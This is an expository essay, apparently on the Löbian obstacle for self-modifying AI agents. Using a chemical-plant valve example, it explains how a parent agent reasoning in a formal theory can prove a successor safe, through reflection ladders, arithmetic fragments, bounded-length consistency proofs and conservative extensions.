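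Two papers partly explain why consistency strength orders the natural theories so neatly. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) suggests that when logicians compare natural theories, they are in practice comparing reflection principles for Π11 statements (those with one universal quantifier over sets), and this comparison is known to be better behaved. In *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering*, Pakhomov and Lazar (2026) prove that consistency strength puts one family of theories in a single line with no infinite descent. The family consists of the theories produced by starting from ACA0 and applying a few reflection operations in any finite combination. It includes ATR0, and its theories together add up to Bar Induction, which extends ACA0 with induction for every formula along every well-ordering. The theory at position α has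 proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α, the ordinal at position α in a series that begins with ε0. Pakhomov and Lazar leave open how many of the natural theories in this range belong to the family.

A designer choosing from the table can therefore reasonably treat strength as a single scale. Walsh quotes the set theorist John Steel's observation that natural theories do not diverge in their arithmetical consequences as they get stronger. Moving to a stronger natural theory lets the agent prove more scripts safe and, as far as anyone has seen, never reverses an earlier verdict. But the scale does not measure truth, as ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) shows, and it may not apply to theories that an agent makes for itself.

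A careful agent might well make a theory like Hamkins's "cautious" version of ZFC, which lists the axioms of ZFC one by one but stops if it ever finds a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. Set theorists expect that no such proof exists, in which case cautious ZFC has exactly the same axioms as ZFC. It is still strictly lower in consistency strength on Hamkins's definition, because consistency statements depend on how a program lists the axioms, and ZFC cannot prove that the two lists agree. A more cautious version, which also stops if it finds a proof that ZFC + Con(ZFC) is inconsistent, is lower again, and the series descends without end. But if the lists do agree, a parent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove a cautious successor consistent, because Gödel's second theorem applies to every computable listing of ZFC's axioms.

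## Why a parent can vouch only for a weaker successor

The difficulty with a cautious successor extends to every successor as strong as its parent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very like itself, with the same goals, so that one pattern repeats from generation to generation.

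When Yudkowsky announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he explained why the paper uses proofs. Even a small independent risk of disaster at each rewrite is too much for an agent that rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance of corruption over 100 rewrites would be about 63%. Statistical testing leaves such a risk at each rewrite. Proofs add none as long as their axioms are true, so the whole chain of rewrites depends on one choice of axioms.

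### The model line by line

The parent reasons in a theory T and the successor in a theory S. They share a goal, which in the chemical plant is that the valve stays shut. An outcome is acceptable if it meets the goal or if nothing important has changed. For each action b open to the successor, let Good(b) be the statement "if the successor does b, the outcome is acceptable". The parent may install the successor only after proving in T that doing so leads to an acceptable outcome. The proof it would like to give runs:

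1. The successor's rule for acting is that it does b only after finding a proof in S of Good(b).
2. By reading the successor's code, the parent proves: for every b, if the successor does b, then S proves Good(b).
3. For every b, if S proves Good(b), then Good(b).
4. From steps 2 and 3: for every b, if the successor does b, then Good(b).
5. Good(b) is itself a conditional, and its condition holds whenever the successor does b. So whatever the successor does, the outcome is acceptable.
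6. If the successor finds no proof, it does nothing, and the parent can prove that this default outcome is acceptable too.
7. The outcome is therefore acceptable in every case, and the parent may install the successor.

The variable b always stays under the quantifier, as the Vingean principle requires. Steps 2 and 6 are ordinary reasoning about a program and a plant. Step 3 goes from "the successor proved it" to "it is true". This inference is uniform reflection for S, and it is the step that Löb's theorem restricts.

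### The step that fails

Suppose the successor uses the parent's own theory, so that S is T, and T proves step 3. If T proves "every action is good", then T proves Good(b) for each b, and step 3 makes each Good(b) true. So T proves "if T proves that every action is good, then every action is good". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is good, including opening the valve. The parent can therefore take step 3 only if the successor's search for proofs would rule out no action.

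Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reach the same point with a slightly different agent. Their agent has a fallback action and an untrusted component that may suggest another action if it proves that the suggestion has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. T could prove this agent's version of step 3 only by proving that the new fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies. They also observe that the designers' own reason for trusting this agent has the same form. The designers believe that T is sound, so they accept what the agent proves in it, but the agent, working inside T, can't make the same argument about its successor.

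Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't help. If S contains all of T's axioms, every proof in T is also a proof in S, so a parent that could take step 3 for S could also take it for T.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) presents the problem as a short puzzle. A program must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. A program wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every later program in every chain of successors that starts from it. A program that says yes to chocolate can win by refusing all successors, but then it can never improve. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of its own code, but then it would refuse a copy with a renamed variable.

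Consider instead a program X that accepts chocolate and accepts a program Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. X is a winner, because what PA proves is true. But PA cannot prove that X is a winner, as *Working through a small tiling result* explains. Let R be a program that refuses chocolate. PA proves that R is not a winner. If X is a winner, X does not accept R, so PA does not prove that R is a winner, so PA is consistent. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so if PA proved that X is a winner, it would also prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove Con(PA), so X rejects its own copy.

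Step 6, about the default outcome, can fail too. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Its default is to carry on as the same proof-searching machine, and Fallenstein and Soares show that this causes a second problem. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory could lead it to accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. Because it can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its default. A default that involves no proofs, such as keeping the valve shut and waiting, avoids the problem.

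Failing at step 3 sometimes protects the agent. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. If it could trust a successor exactly like itself, it could reason that it doesn't need to press the button now, because its next version will either press it or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Every version would reason the same way, so none would press it. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button.

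### From set theory down to fragments of arithmetic

Step 3 does work when S is sufficiently weaker than T. For example, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) can prove that everything PA proves is true. The natural numbers form a set in ZF, so ZF can define truth for arithmetical sentences about that set, starting with equations and building up through the quantifiers. ZF then proves that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth, and extends this to all of PA's theorems by induction on the length of the proof. A parent that uses ZF can therefore install a successor that uses PA, for any goal that PA can express.

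PA can't apply this argument to itself, because by Tarski's theorem it can't define arithmetical truth. But for any fixed n, it can define truth for formulas with up to n blocks of quantifiers. Logicians write Σₙ for formulas that begin with "there is" and have n alternating blocks of quantifiers before the mechanical check, and Πₙ for those that begin with "for every". IΣₙ is the fragment of PA that allows induction only for Σₙ formulas. A proof in IΣₙ may use lemmas with more quantifier blocks, but a standard procedure called partial cut elimination rewrites the proof so that its lemmas stay within Σₙ. PA can then use a limited definition of truth to check, line by line, that the proof leads to a true conclusion.

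So PA proves the consistency of IΣ₁, of IΣ₂ and of every later fragment individually, but it cannot prove in a single statement that they are all consistent. Any proof in PA uses finitely many induction axioms and therefore lies inside some IΣₙ, so a proof that every IΣₙ is consistent would also prove Con(PA). A parent that reasons in PA therefore has to choose a particular n before it builds anything. Program X from the chocolate puzzle refuses its own copy but accepts a version that uses IΣ₁ or IΣ₁₀₀₀ in place of PA.

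The fragments can also vouch for one another, each for the one below. This follows from a theorem of Daniel Leivant and Lev Beklemishev, which *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* uses to connect reflection with induction. For n ≥ 1, IΣₙ has exactly the same theorems as EFA together with uniform reflection for EFA's proofs of Σₙ₊₁ formulas. The argument that IΣₙ₊₁ proves Con(IΣₙ) is then short:

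1. A single Πₙ₊₂ sentence, Φ, sums up all the axioms of IΣₙ.
2. Suppose that IΣₙ proves 0 = 1. Then EFA proves ¬Φ, which is a Σₙ₊₂ statement.
3. By the theorem, IΣₙ₊₁ includes reflection for EFA's proofs of Σₙ₊₂ statements, so ¬Φ is true.
4. But IΣₙ₊₁ contains all the axioms of IΣₙ and therefore proves Φ. This is a contradiction, so IΣₙ is consistent.

Much the same argument works with any other Σₙ₊₂ statement in place of 0 = 1, and shows that the statement is true if IΣₙ proves it. That covers claims that a script never opens the valve, that it halts, and that it halts on every input. Trusting proofs of statements of every complexity requires a stronger theory. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that PRA plus uniform reflection for PRA, with no limit on the formulas, gives all of PA.

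A parent that starts in ZF could therefore install a successor in PA, which installs one in IΣ₁₀₀₀, which installs one in IΣ₉₉₉, and so on down to IΣ₁ and then EFA, for a total of 1,002 successors. The agent in PA could have chosen a larger fragment, but any choice would have fixed the number of remaining steps down through the fragments.

### What each step loses

Each successor in this chain proves less than its parent, and can prove that fewer programs halt. The fast-growing hierarchy, a standard family of functions, gives a way to measure this loss. It starts with F_0(x) = x + 1, and each later function repeats the one before it. F_1(x) applies F_0 to x a total of x + 1 times, which gives 2x + 1, and F_2 does the same with F_1 and grows exponentially. F_ω comes after all the finite stages. It is defined by F_ω(x) = F_x(x) and grows about as fast as the Ackermann function. The construction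 continues through the larger ordinals. Let G₁ be F_ω, G₂ the function at ω^ω, G₃ the function at ω^ω^ω, and so on, adding one ω to the tower each time.

*A Uniform Characterization of Σ₁-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (Freund, 2015) gives a detailed proof that two claims are equivalent. The first is that every Σ₁ statement provable in IΣₙ, such as "this program halts on this input", is true. The second is that the program for Gₙ halts on every input. IΣₙ can't prove the first claim, so it can't prove the second either, while IΣₙ₊₁ can prove both.

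| Successor's theory | Proof-theoretic ordinal | A function it cannot prove total | A parent that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | ε₀ | F at ε₀ | ZF |
| IΣ₃ | ω^ω^ω^ω | G₃, the function at ω^ω^ω | IΣ₄ |
| IΣ₂ | ω^ω^ω | G₂, the function at ω^ω | IΣ₃ |
| IΣ₁ | ω^ω | G₁, which is F_ω | IΣ₂ |

For the fragments, the ordinal in the second column is one exponential above the one in the third. Proving that the function at an ordinal is total requires induction along that ordinal for a Π₂ statement, which is harder than proving that the ordinal is well-ordered. For PA, the two ordinals are equal because ω^ε₀ = ε₀.

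Suppose each controller in the plant has to approve routines that must eventually answer every alarm. A parent in IΣ₂ can approve a routine that takes about F_ω(x) steps to answer alarm number x, but its successor in IΣ₁ would refuse it. A successor in IΣ₂ could not prove the size-change test sound, and one in PA could not prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0. The parent in IΣ₂ can also prove the safety of a script that searches for a contradiction in IΣ₁ and opens the valve if it finds one, but its successor in IΣ₁ cannot.

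None of these losses makes a successor dangerous, since it only turns down more good options. But the losses accumulate, and it would be odd to aim for a self-improving agent that gets worse at mathematics with each improvement.

For each n, PA proves that Gₙ is total. But it can't prove the single statement that all of them are total, because that statement is equivalent to the totality of the function at ε₀, which PA can't prove. IΣ₁ proves Freund's equivalence for all n ≥ 2 at once, so this limitation is the same as PA's inability to vouch for all of its fragments together.

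### The reflection ladder

A designer who wants more generations of successors can start from a stronger theory. If T is a sound theory, T+1 is T together with uniform reflection for T, T+2 is T+1 together with uniform reflection for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses one of these theories can vouch for a successor that uses the one before it. Fallenstein and Soares describe this sequence over ZFC, where an agent that starts with ZFC+7 can rewrite itself seven times. It then reaches ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite this way. Starting with a stronger theory also requires stronger assumptions. To show that all the theories in the sequence are consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which ZFC cannot prove.

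The theory T+ω combines all the finite rungs and proves reflection for each of them. The ladder then continues with T+(ω+1), which adds reflection for T+ω. *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (2018) defines the theory on any rung α as T together with reflection for the theory on every rung below α. This definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma permits, and α can be any position in a well-ordering that has a suitably simple arithmetical definition. Over PA, each finite rung moves the proof-theoretic ordinal one place along the series ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, and so on. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) uses this link between reflection and ordinals to calculate the ordinals of many theories by iterating reflection.

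However high an agent starts, its chain of successors is finite. Assume that the theories on the ladder are consistent:

1. Suppose a parent on rung α vouches for a successor on rung β. Then T+α proves uniform reflection for T+β.
2. If β were α or higher, T+β would contain all the axioms of T+α. T+α would then prove reflection for itself, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So β is lower than α.
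3. A chain of successors therefore gives a strictly falling sequence of ordinals.
4. Ordinals are well-ordered, so no such sequence goes on forever.

For example, an agent on rung ω·2 might install a successor on rung ω + 5. Five steps later, the chain reaches rung ω. The agent there has to pick a successor on a finite rung, say the millionth. After a million more steps, the chain reaches T, having produced 1,000,007 successors. The agent on rung ω could have picked any other finite rung, so nobody could have bounded the chain's length at the start. A discussion titled *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* reaches the same conclusion about a related construction, in which chains may be arbitrarily long but never infinite.

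A parent that only needs to know that the valve stays shut can use consistency in place of full reflection, which makes each step in the chain much smaller. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) describes a theorem of Ulf Schmerl that converts one kind of step into the other. Over PRA, one round of reflection for Πₙ₊₁ statements proves the same Πₙ statements as ω rounds of reflection for Πₙ statements, and α rounds of the first kind match ω^α rounds of the second. Repeating this conversion yields the ε₀ that Beklemishev's measure assigns to PA.

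Logicians have divided even the single step from PA to PA + Con(PA) into smaller ones. "Slow consistency" asserts that IΣₙ is consistent for every n at which the function at ε₀ has a value. Since PA can't prove that this function always has a value, the assertion is weaker than Con(PA). According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), it takes ε₀ rounds of slow consistency to reach Con(PA). These finer hierarchies allow longer chains, but ordinals still index their levels, so the chains still end. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* avoids this limit only by using theories outside such hierarchies.

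Finite descent is a mild limit on the number of generations. An agent on rung ω can put its first successor on rung 10^100, and every agent in the chain will still be able to prove everything that T proves. The more serious limitation is that no agent can vouch for an equal. Two copies of the same agent cannot approve each other, and a successor can't hand control back to its parent. A rewrite that only speeds up one subroutine uses up a rung if the parent justifies it by steps 1 to 7. The designer also has to believe T+ω to get an agent that needs only T for its everyday work.

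### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat the descent as a sign that their formal model lacks something a reasonable agent would have. They name four properties that a better account should provide:

- Indefinitely tiling trust: an agent can approve a successor, which approves another, without end and without the theories getting weaker.
- Reflectively coherent quantified belief: an agent that believes "for every n, I would believe A(n)" also believes "for every n, A(n)".
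- Reflective trust: an agent can endorse the conclusions that its own way of reasoning will lead it to.
- Naturalistic trust: an agent can rely on sound reasoning that takes place elsewhere in the world, such as in another machine, just as it relies on its own.

The ladder rules out the first property by construction. PA lacks the second, since it proves "for every n, PA proves that IΣₙ is consistent" but doesn't prove "for every n, IΣₙ is consistent". Löb's theorem rules out the simplest form of the third. It also rules out the fourth whenever the other machine uses a theory at least as strong as the agent's. Naturalistic trust, as described in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, includes trust in an adviser that only thinks and never acts.

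The obstacle arises in an unrealistic model, so it does not predict that self-improving AI will get stuck. In announcing the paper, Yudkowsky described its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and conceded that first-order logic suits the inside of a computer chip much better than most of the world. He defended the work by analogy with chess. Someone who could not explain how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would be confused about the game, although knowing how to do so is a long way from building Deep Blue. In the comments, he added that a definite model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it fails to do. One commenter replied that this model might be only one of 10^10 equally plausible models of a future AI, which would make work on it very unlikely to matter.

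The commenter's objection counts against using the model to forecast what AI developers will build. It counts much less against using the model to choose a base theory, because anyone who builds an agent that acts only on proofs will face Löb's theorem, whatever other designs exist. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the requirement of proof and study tiling in agents that maximize expected utility.

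## How much trust each kind of safety claim needs

In the parent's argument for installing a successor, step 3 is that whatever the successor's theory S proves good is good. The goal determines how much the parent must assume about S to take this step. The parent only has to assume that S is consistent if the goal is that something never happens, such as the valve opening, but if the goal is that something eventually happens, it must also assume that S is right about which programs halt.

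### Claims that something never happens

The argument about the valve applies to every Π⁰₁ statement. Suppose a consistent theory T, containing at least Robinson arithmetic, proves "every number passes check F". If some number n failed the check, T would also prove that n fails, because the check takes finitely many steps, and T would be inconsistent. So every Π⁰₁ theorem of T is true, even if T has false axioms about infinite sets. This applies to any conjecture with an equivalent Π⁰₁ form, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

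Some claims that contain the word "never" are not Π⁰₁. "The controller never puts the plant into a state from which it can't be restarted" means that for every state the plant reaches, some sequence of actions restarts it, which is a Π⁰₂ statement. It becomes Π⁰₁ if the designer limits the length of the restart sequence, because a computer can then try every sequence up to that length.

### Claims that something eventually happens

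A theory's consistency is not enough reason to trust the Σ⁰₁ claims it proves, as the earlier example of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) and the siren showed. PA + ¬Con(PA) likewise proves, wrongly, that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed, but for each n it correctly proves that the search has found nothing by step n. If a siren sounds when the search succeeds, an agent using this theory would know at every step that the siren has not sounded yet but would still wrongly expect it to sound later, and no observation would ever reveal the mistake.

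An agent needs T to be sound for Σ⁰₁ statements in order to trust its proofs that programs halt. Soundness for Σ⁰₁ statements also implies soundness for Π⁰₂ statements. If T proves "for every alarm x, the controller answers x at some step", then for each particular alarm it proves the Σ⁰₁ statement that the controller answers it. Each of these statements is true because T is sound for Σ⁰₁ statements, so the general claim is true as well.

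A designer can often avoid the extra assumption by setting a deadline. "The controller answers alarm number x within 1,000 + x² steps" is a Π⁰₁ statement, because one can check it for any x by running the controller for that many steps. Proving the time limit as well is more work for the agent, but if its theory is consistent, any statement of this kind that it proves is true.

### The levels above consistency

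In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) call a theory n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πₙ statement. They note that EFA proves n-consistency equivalent both to soundness for Σₙ statements and to soundness for Πₙ₊₁ statements. Ordinary consistency is the case n = 0.

| Level | Theorems it guarantees | In the plant | A theory at this level but not the next |
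|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π⁰₁ | the script never opens the valve | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| 1-consistency | Σ⁰₁ and Π⁰₂ | the siren sounds; the controller answers every alarm | PA + the negation of the Paris–Harrington principle |
| 2-consistency | Σ⁰₂ and Π⁰₃ | the heater setting eventually stops changing; it does so for every target temperature | PA + "PA is not 2-consistent" |

Arithmetic can define truth for one class at a time, so for each class a single sentence, called a partial reflection principle, can state that every theorem of T in that class is true. The lowest, for Π⁰₁ statements, is equivalent to Con(T), because a consistent T has only true Π⁰₁ theorems and an inconsistent T proves "0 = 1". *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* notes that even S¹₂ proves this equivalence, though it is weaker than EFA and its provably total functions are those computable in polynomial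 time.

Each level requires a new assumption. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) illustrates this with the Paris–Harrington principle, PH, which PA proves equivalent to its own 1-consistency. PA + PH can't prove that PA does not refute PH, since that would amount to PA + PH proving its own consistency. Adding the 2-consistency of PA is enough to prove it. If PA refuted PH, the Σ⁰₂ statement ¬PH would be true by 2-consistency, but 2-consistency also implies 1-consistency and therefore PH. Freund's *Slow Reflection* (2016) gives the general result, due to Kreisel and Lévy, that for every n ≥ 1, PA with reflection for Πₙ statements does not prove reflection for Πₙ₊₁ statements.

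### What the parent still can't prove

A goal like keeping the valve shut requires only Con(S), but the obstacle remains. A parent that reasons in T and wants a successor that also reasons in T would still have to prove Con(T), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent.

Having several agents in a circle, each proving the next one's theory consistent, doesn't help either. Suppose T₀ proves Con(T₁), T₁ proves Con(T₂), and T₂ proves Con(T₀). T₀ can also prove that T₁ proves Con(T₂). Since Con(T₂) is a Π⁰₁ statement and T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₀ proves Con(T₂) too. Repeating the argument shows that T₀ proves Con(T₀), so T₀ is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Łełyk and Walsh point out that this rules out circles of any length.

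In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), Sergei Artemov disputes the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. He argues that the consistency of PA is properly a series of statements: "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1" and so on. PA proves each of them, and the single formula Con(PA) is stronger than the series. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) says that PA can give a "selector proof" of the whole series. This consists of a program that writes a PA proof of each statement and a PA proof that the program always succeeds.

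A selector proof does not give the parent what it needs, whatever its merits as an account of consistency. The same paper lists a selector proof in PA for the claim that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, although PA can't prove the claim itself. Step 3 is likewise a claim about all scripts at once. To get from "for every n, PA proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1" to "for every n, n is not a proof of 0 = 1", the parent would again have to infer that what PA proves is true.

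### Trust up to a fixed length

Real successors run for a limited time and find proofs of limited length. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it proves Con(T, n) for each fixed n, because there are finitely many candidate proofs to check. Checking them one at a time is infeasible, since there are about 10^301,030 strings of a million bits.

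Much shorter proofs exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known bounds. For a wide class of theories T, including PA and ZF, T has a proof of Con(T, n) whose length in symbols is polynomial in n. This works because a short proof contains only formulas of limited complexity, so T can use a definition of truth that covers only such formulas, as PA does to prove its fragments consistent.

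Harvey Friedman proved that a theory's shortest proof that it has no contradiction provable in at most n symbols must itself have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on the theory. His argument uses a finite version of Gödel's sentence, which states that it has no proof of at most n symbols. If proofs may name an object once they have shown that one exists, as mathematicians routinely do, the lower bound rises to about n/(log n)² symbols, and a constant multiple of n is enough for finitely axiomatized theories such as ACA0. An agent doesn't have to search for these proofs, because a program can write them out in polynomial time (*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, 2020).

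These results let a parent install a successor that uses its own theory, for a limited time. Suppose both use T, the successor accepts only proofs of at most n symbols, and it runs each script for at most H steps. The Π⁰₁ argument then works with lengths attached:

1. Suppose the successor runs a script that opens the valve within H steps.
2. Writing out the run gives a proof in T that the script opens the valve. Its length is polynomial in n and H.
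3. Joining this to the successor's proof that the script is safe gives a contradiction in T with at most m symbols, where m is also polynomial in n and H.
4. T proves Con(T, m) in a number of symbols polynomial in m, so the parent can rule this out.

The parent never has to look at a script. The same argument applies to the claim that the siren sounds within H steps, because if that claim were false, running the script for H steps would refute it. So within a fixed horizon, a claim that something happens needs no more trust than a claim that it doesn't.

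The proof is long but finite. Ten years at one step per second is about 300 million steps. If writing out each step takes 1,000 symbols, m is at least 3 × 10¹¹, and even with the linear bound the proof would fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. For a handful of scripts, the parent would need far less computation to check the successor's proofs itself. The long proof is worthwhile only if the successor will make too many decisions for the parent to follow.

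The successor may install a successor of its own, and its proof that this is safe must fit within its own limit of n symbols. If proving Con(T, m) takes m² symbols, a parent with a limit of 10¹² can trust a successor with a limit of at most 10⁶, which can trust one with a limit of 10³, and so on, all using the same theory. Nobody knows whether the limits have to shrink, because the known lower bounds on the length of these proofs are below m. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that reason about each other's code in a version of PA. It calls the question of whether Con(T, n) has a proof of about n symbols the "bounded consistency problem", and reports it as open for the system it studies.

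### Stronger successors over a finite horizon

The length of the proof needed for a finite guarantee depends on how the successor's theory compares with the parent's. The table gives the length of a PA proof that the successor's theory has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer.

| Successor's theory | Length of the parent's proof in PA |
|---|---|
| IΣ₁ | about log n |
| PA | polynomial in n |
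| PA + ¬Con(PA) | polynomial in n |
| PA + slow consistency | polynomial in n |
| PA + Con(PA) | exponential by the known method; Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial is enough |

The proofs in the first row are short because PA proves outright that IΣ₁ is consistent, and the only remaining step is to substitute n, which takes about log n digits to write. The third row follows from a theorem in Monroe (2026), *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*. If T has short proofs of its own finite consistency statements, and S¹₂ proves that Con(T) implies Con(T + φ), then T also has short proofs of the finite consistency statements for T + φ.

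Pudlák's conjecture in the last row is still open. Proving it would also show that P ≠ NP, so the lack of a proof is weak evidence against the conjecture. It matters to designers who doubt the stronger theory. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic named Ulphia who accepts only some weak system and wants to know whether searching for a contradiction in PA is pointless. If conjectures of this kind are true, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she may reasonably keep looking for a contradiction.

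Slow consistency is a case where a stronger successor requires little extra trust. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced this weakened form of Con(PA), which PA still can't prove. It amounts to the consistency of PA under a slow listing of its axioms, in which induction for Σₙ formulas appears only at step F_ε₀(n). Here F_ε₀ is the function at ε₀ in the fast-growing hierarchy.

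*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* shows that PA proves, in polynomially many symbols, that PA + slow consistency has no contradiction of up to n symbols. This works because IΣ₁ proves that there is no such contradiction if F_ε₀(n) has a value, and PA has a short proof that it has one for each particular n, even when computing that value is infeasible. The result also holds for a slow form of reflection for Π⁰₂ statements, which lets the successor prove that a function is total when PA can't. So over a finite horizon, a parent in PA can install a successor that can prove more than it can about which programs halt. The method fails for ordinary Con(PA).

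Slow reflection also helps a parent with no time limit. Freund proves that if PA is consistent, so is PA with slow reflection for every formula, and PA can prove this implication. A parent in PA + Con(PA) can therefore trust a successor in PA with slow reflection to keep the valve shut forever. The successor can prove some programs total that its parent can't, because Con(PA) is a true Π⁰₁ statement and adds no provably total functions to PA. The parent can't rely on the successor's halting proofs, since it knows only that the successor's theory is consistent.

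### One proof for every length

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem rules out replacing a parent's separate proofs for each horizon with a single proof that, for every k, any proof within limit k can be trusted. The theorem applies when T proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k at once, where p(k) is a statement such as "script number k is safe" and □ₘ means "there is a proof of at most m characters".

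The limit f(k) must grow fast enough to leave room for the proofs in the argument. Writing k takes about log k digits, and a proof becomes longer when T has to prove that it exists. Critch estimates that in practical systems this lengthens proofs by only a constant factor, in which case f(k) just has to outgrow every multiple of log k. The argument follows the unbounded proof while counting characters:

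1. Choose g(k) to grow faster than log k but slower than f(k), with enough room between them for the lengthening.
2. By a version of the diagonal lemma, choose a formula B(k) that T proves equivalent to "□_g(k) B(k) → p(k)".
3. If B(k) has a proof of g(k) characters, T can also prove that this proof exists. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k) that is shorter than f(k) for large k.
4. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So T proves □_g(k) B(k) → p(k), and hence B(k), for all large k in a single proof.
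5. Applying that single proof to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. By step 4, p(k) follows.

If a single proof let a parent trust its own theory at every proof length, the parent would therefore prove that every script past some number is safe, including any that open the valve. The theorem doesn't apply if f(k) stays below log k, but that doesn't help, because a proof that short can't specify script k.

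The same theorem makes some claims about agents surprisingly easy to prove. Critch's FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other once the limit is large enough, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Their design guarantees that if there is a short proof that they cooperate, then they cooperate, and by the theorem this guarantee is enough to prove that they do.

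Claims that a search will fail can be harder to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a sound theory it can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, but the theory has no proof of this in k symbols or fewer. In the plant, a controller might keep the valve shut only because it found no proof that opening the valve is safe. A second controller with the same limit on proof length might be unable to prove that the valve will stay shut, even though it will.

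## Conservative extensions: more expression without new theorems

A successor may need a richer language rather than new theorems. Statements in PA are only about natural numbers, but a controller for the chemical plant might model temperature with real numbers and continuous functions. Second-order arithmetic represents these as sets of natural numbers. Some theories add this vocabulary to PA without proving anything new about the natural numbers.

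A theory S is a conservative extension of a theory T if S proves everything T proves, and every theorem of S in T's language is also a theorem of T. Conservativity can also be limited to one class of statements, so S is Π⁰₂-conservative over T if every Π⁰₂ theorem of S is a theorem of T. *conservative extensions*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes the added vocabulary as a tool that makes theorems easier to prove without committing anyone to the existence of more things. The post restates Hilbert's program as the claim that ZFC is Π⁰₁-conservative over PRA. Gödel's second theorem refutes this claim.

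Conservativity preserves consistency. If S proved 0 = 1, then T would prove it too, because 0 = 1 is a sentence of T's language. The argument also works for Π⁰₁- or Π⁰₂-conservativity, since 0 = 1 belongs to both classes. Π⁰₂-conservativity also preserves soundness for Π⁰₂ sentences. If all of T's Π⁰₂ theorems are true, then so are all of S's. A designer who trusts T's proofs that a controller answers every alarm can therefore trust S's proofs of the same claim.

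### Sets of numbers and classes of sets

ACA0 adds sets of numbers to PA and is conservative over it for every arithmetical statement. The usual proof runs:

1. Suppose PA does not prove an arithmetical statement A. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA has a model in which A is false.
2. Keep the numbers of this model, and add as sets all the collections of numbers that arithmetical formulas define in it.
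3. ACA0's axiom that arithmetical definitions give sets holds here, because replacing each set in a definition by its own definition gives another arithmetical formula. Induction for sets holds because PA already has induction for the formulas that define them.
4. A is still false, since it mentions only numbers and the numbers have not changed. So ACA0 doesn't prove A.

Simpson explains that the 0 in ACA0 marks restricted induction, and that the version with induction for every formula has higher consistency strength. That unrestricted version proves Con(PA), so it is not conservative over PA.

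Gödel–Bernays set theory, also known as NBG, does for ZFC what ACA0 does for PA. It adds classes, such as the class of all sets, and needs only finitely many axioms where ZFC needs infinitely many. *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) gives the conservation result for the versions without the axiom of choice: if class theory proves a sentence about sets, then so does ZF. The argument for ACA0 carries over, with definable classes in place of definable sets. (Some versions of NBG include a choice axiom for classes, which calls for a harder proof.)

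### Infinite methods for finitist conclusions

WKL0 is Π⁰₂-conservative over PRA, by a theorem of Harvey Friedman. One way to prove this has three steps:

1. WKL0 proves no Π¹₁ statement that RCA0 doesn't. Leo Harrington showed that one can add paths through infinite trees to a countable model of RCA0 until it becomes a model of WKL0, without changing its numbers. If a statement about every set fails for some set in the old model, it still fails for that set in the new one.
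2. RCA0 proves the same arithmetical statements as IΣ₁, by much the same argument as for ACA0 and PA.
3. IΣ₁ proves the same Π⁰₂ statements as PRA, by a theorem of Charles Parsons and Grigori Mints.

Only the third step limits the result to Π⁰₂ statements. Some induction axioms of IΣ₁ are more complex than Π⁰₂, and PRA does not prove all of them.

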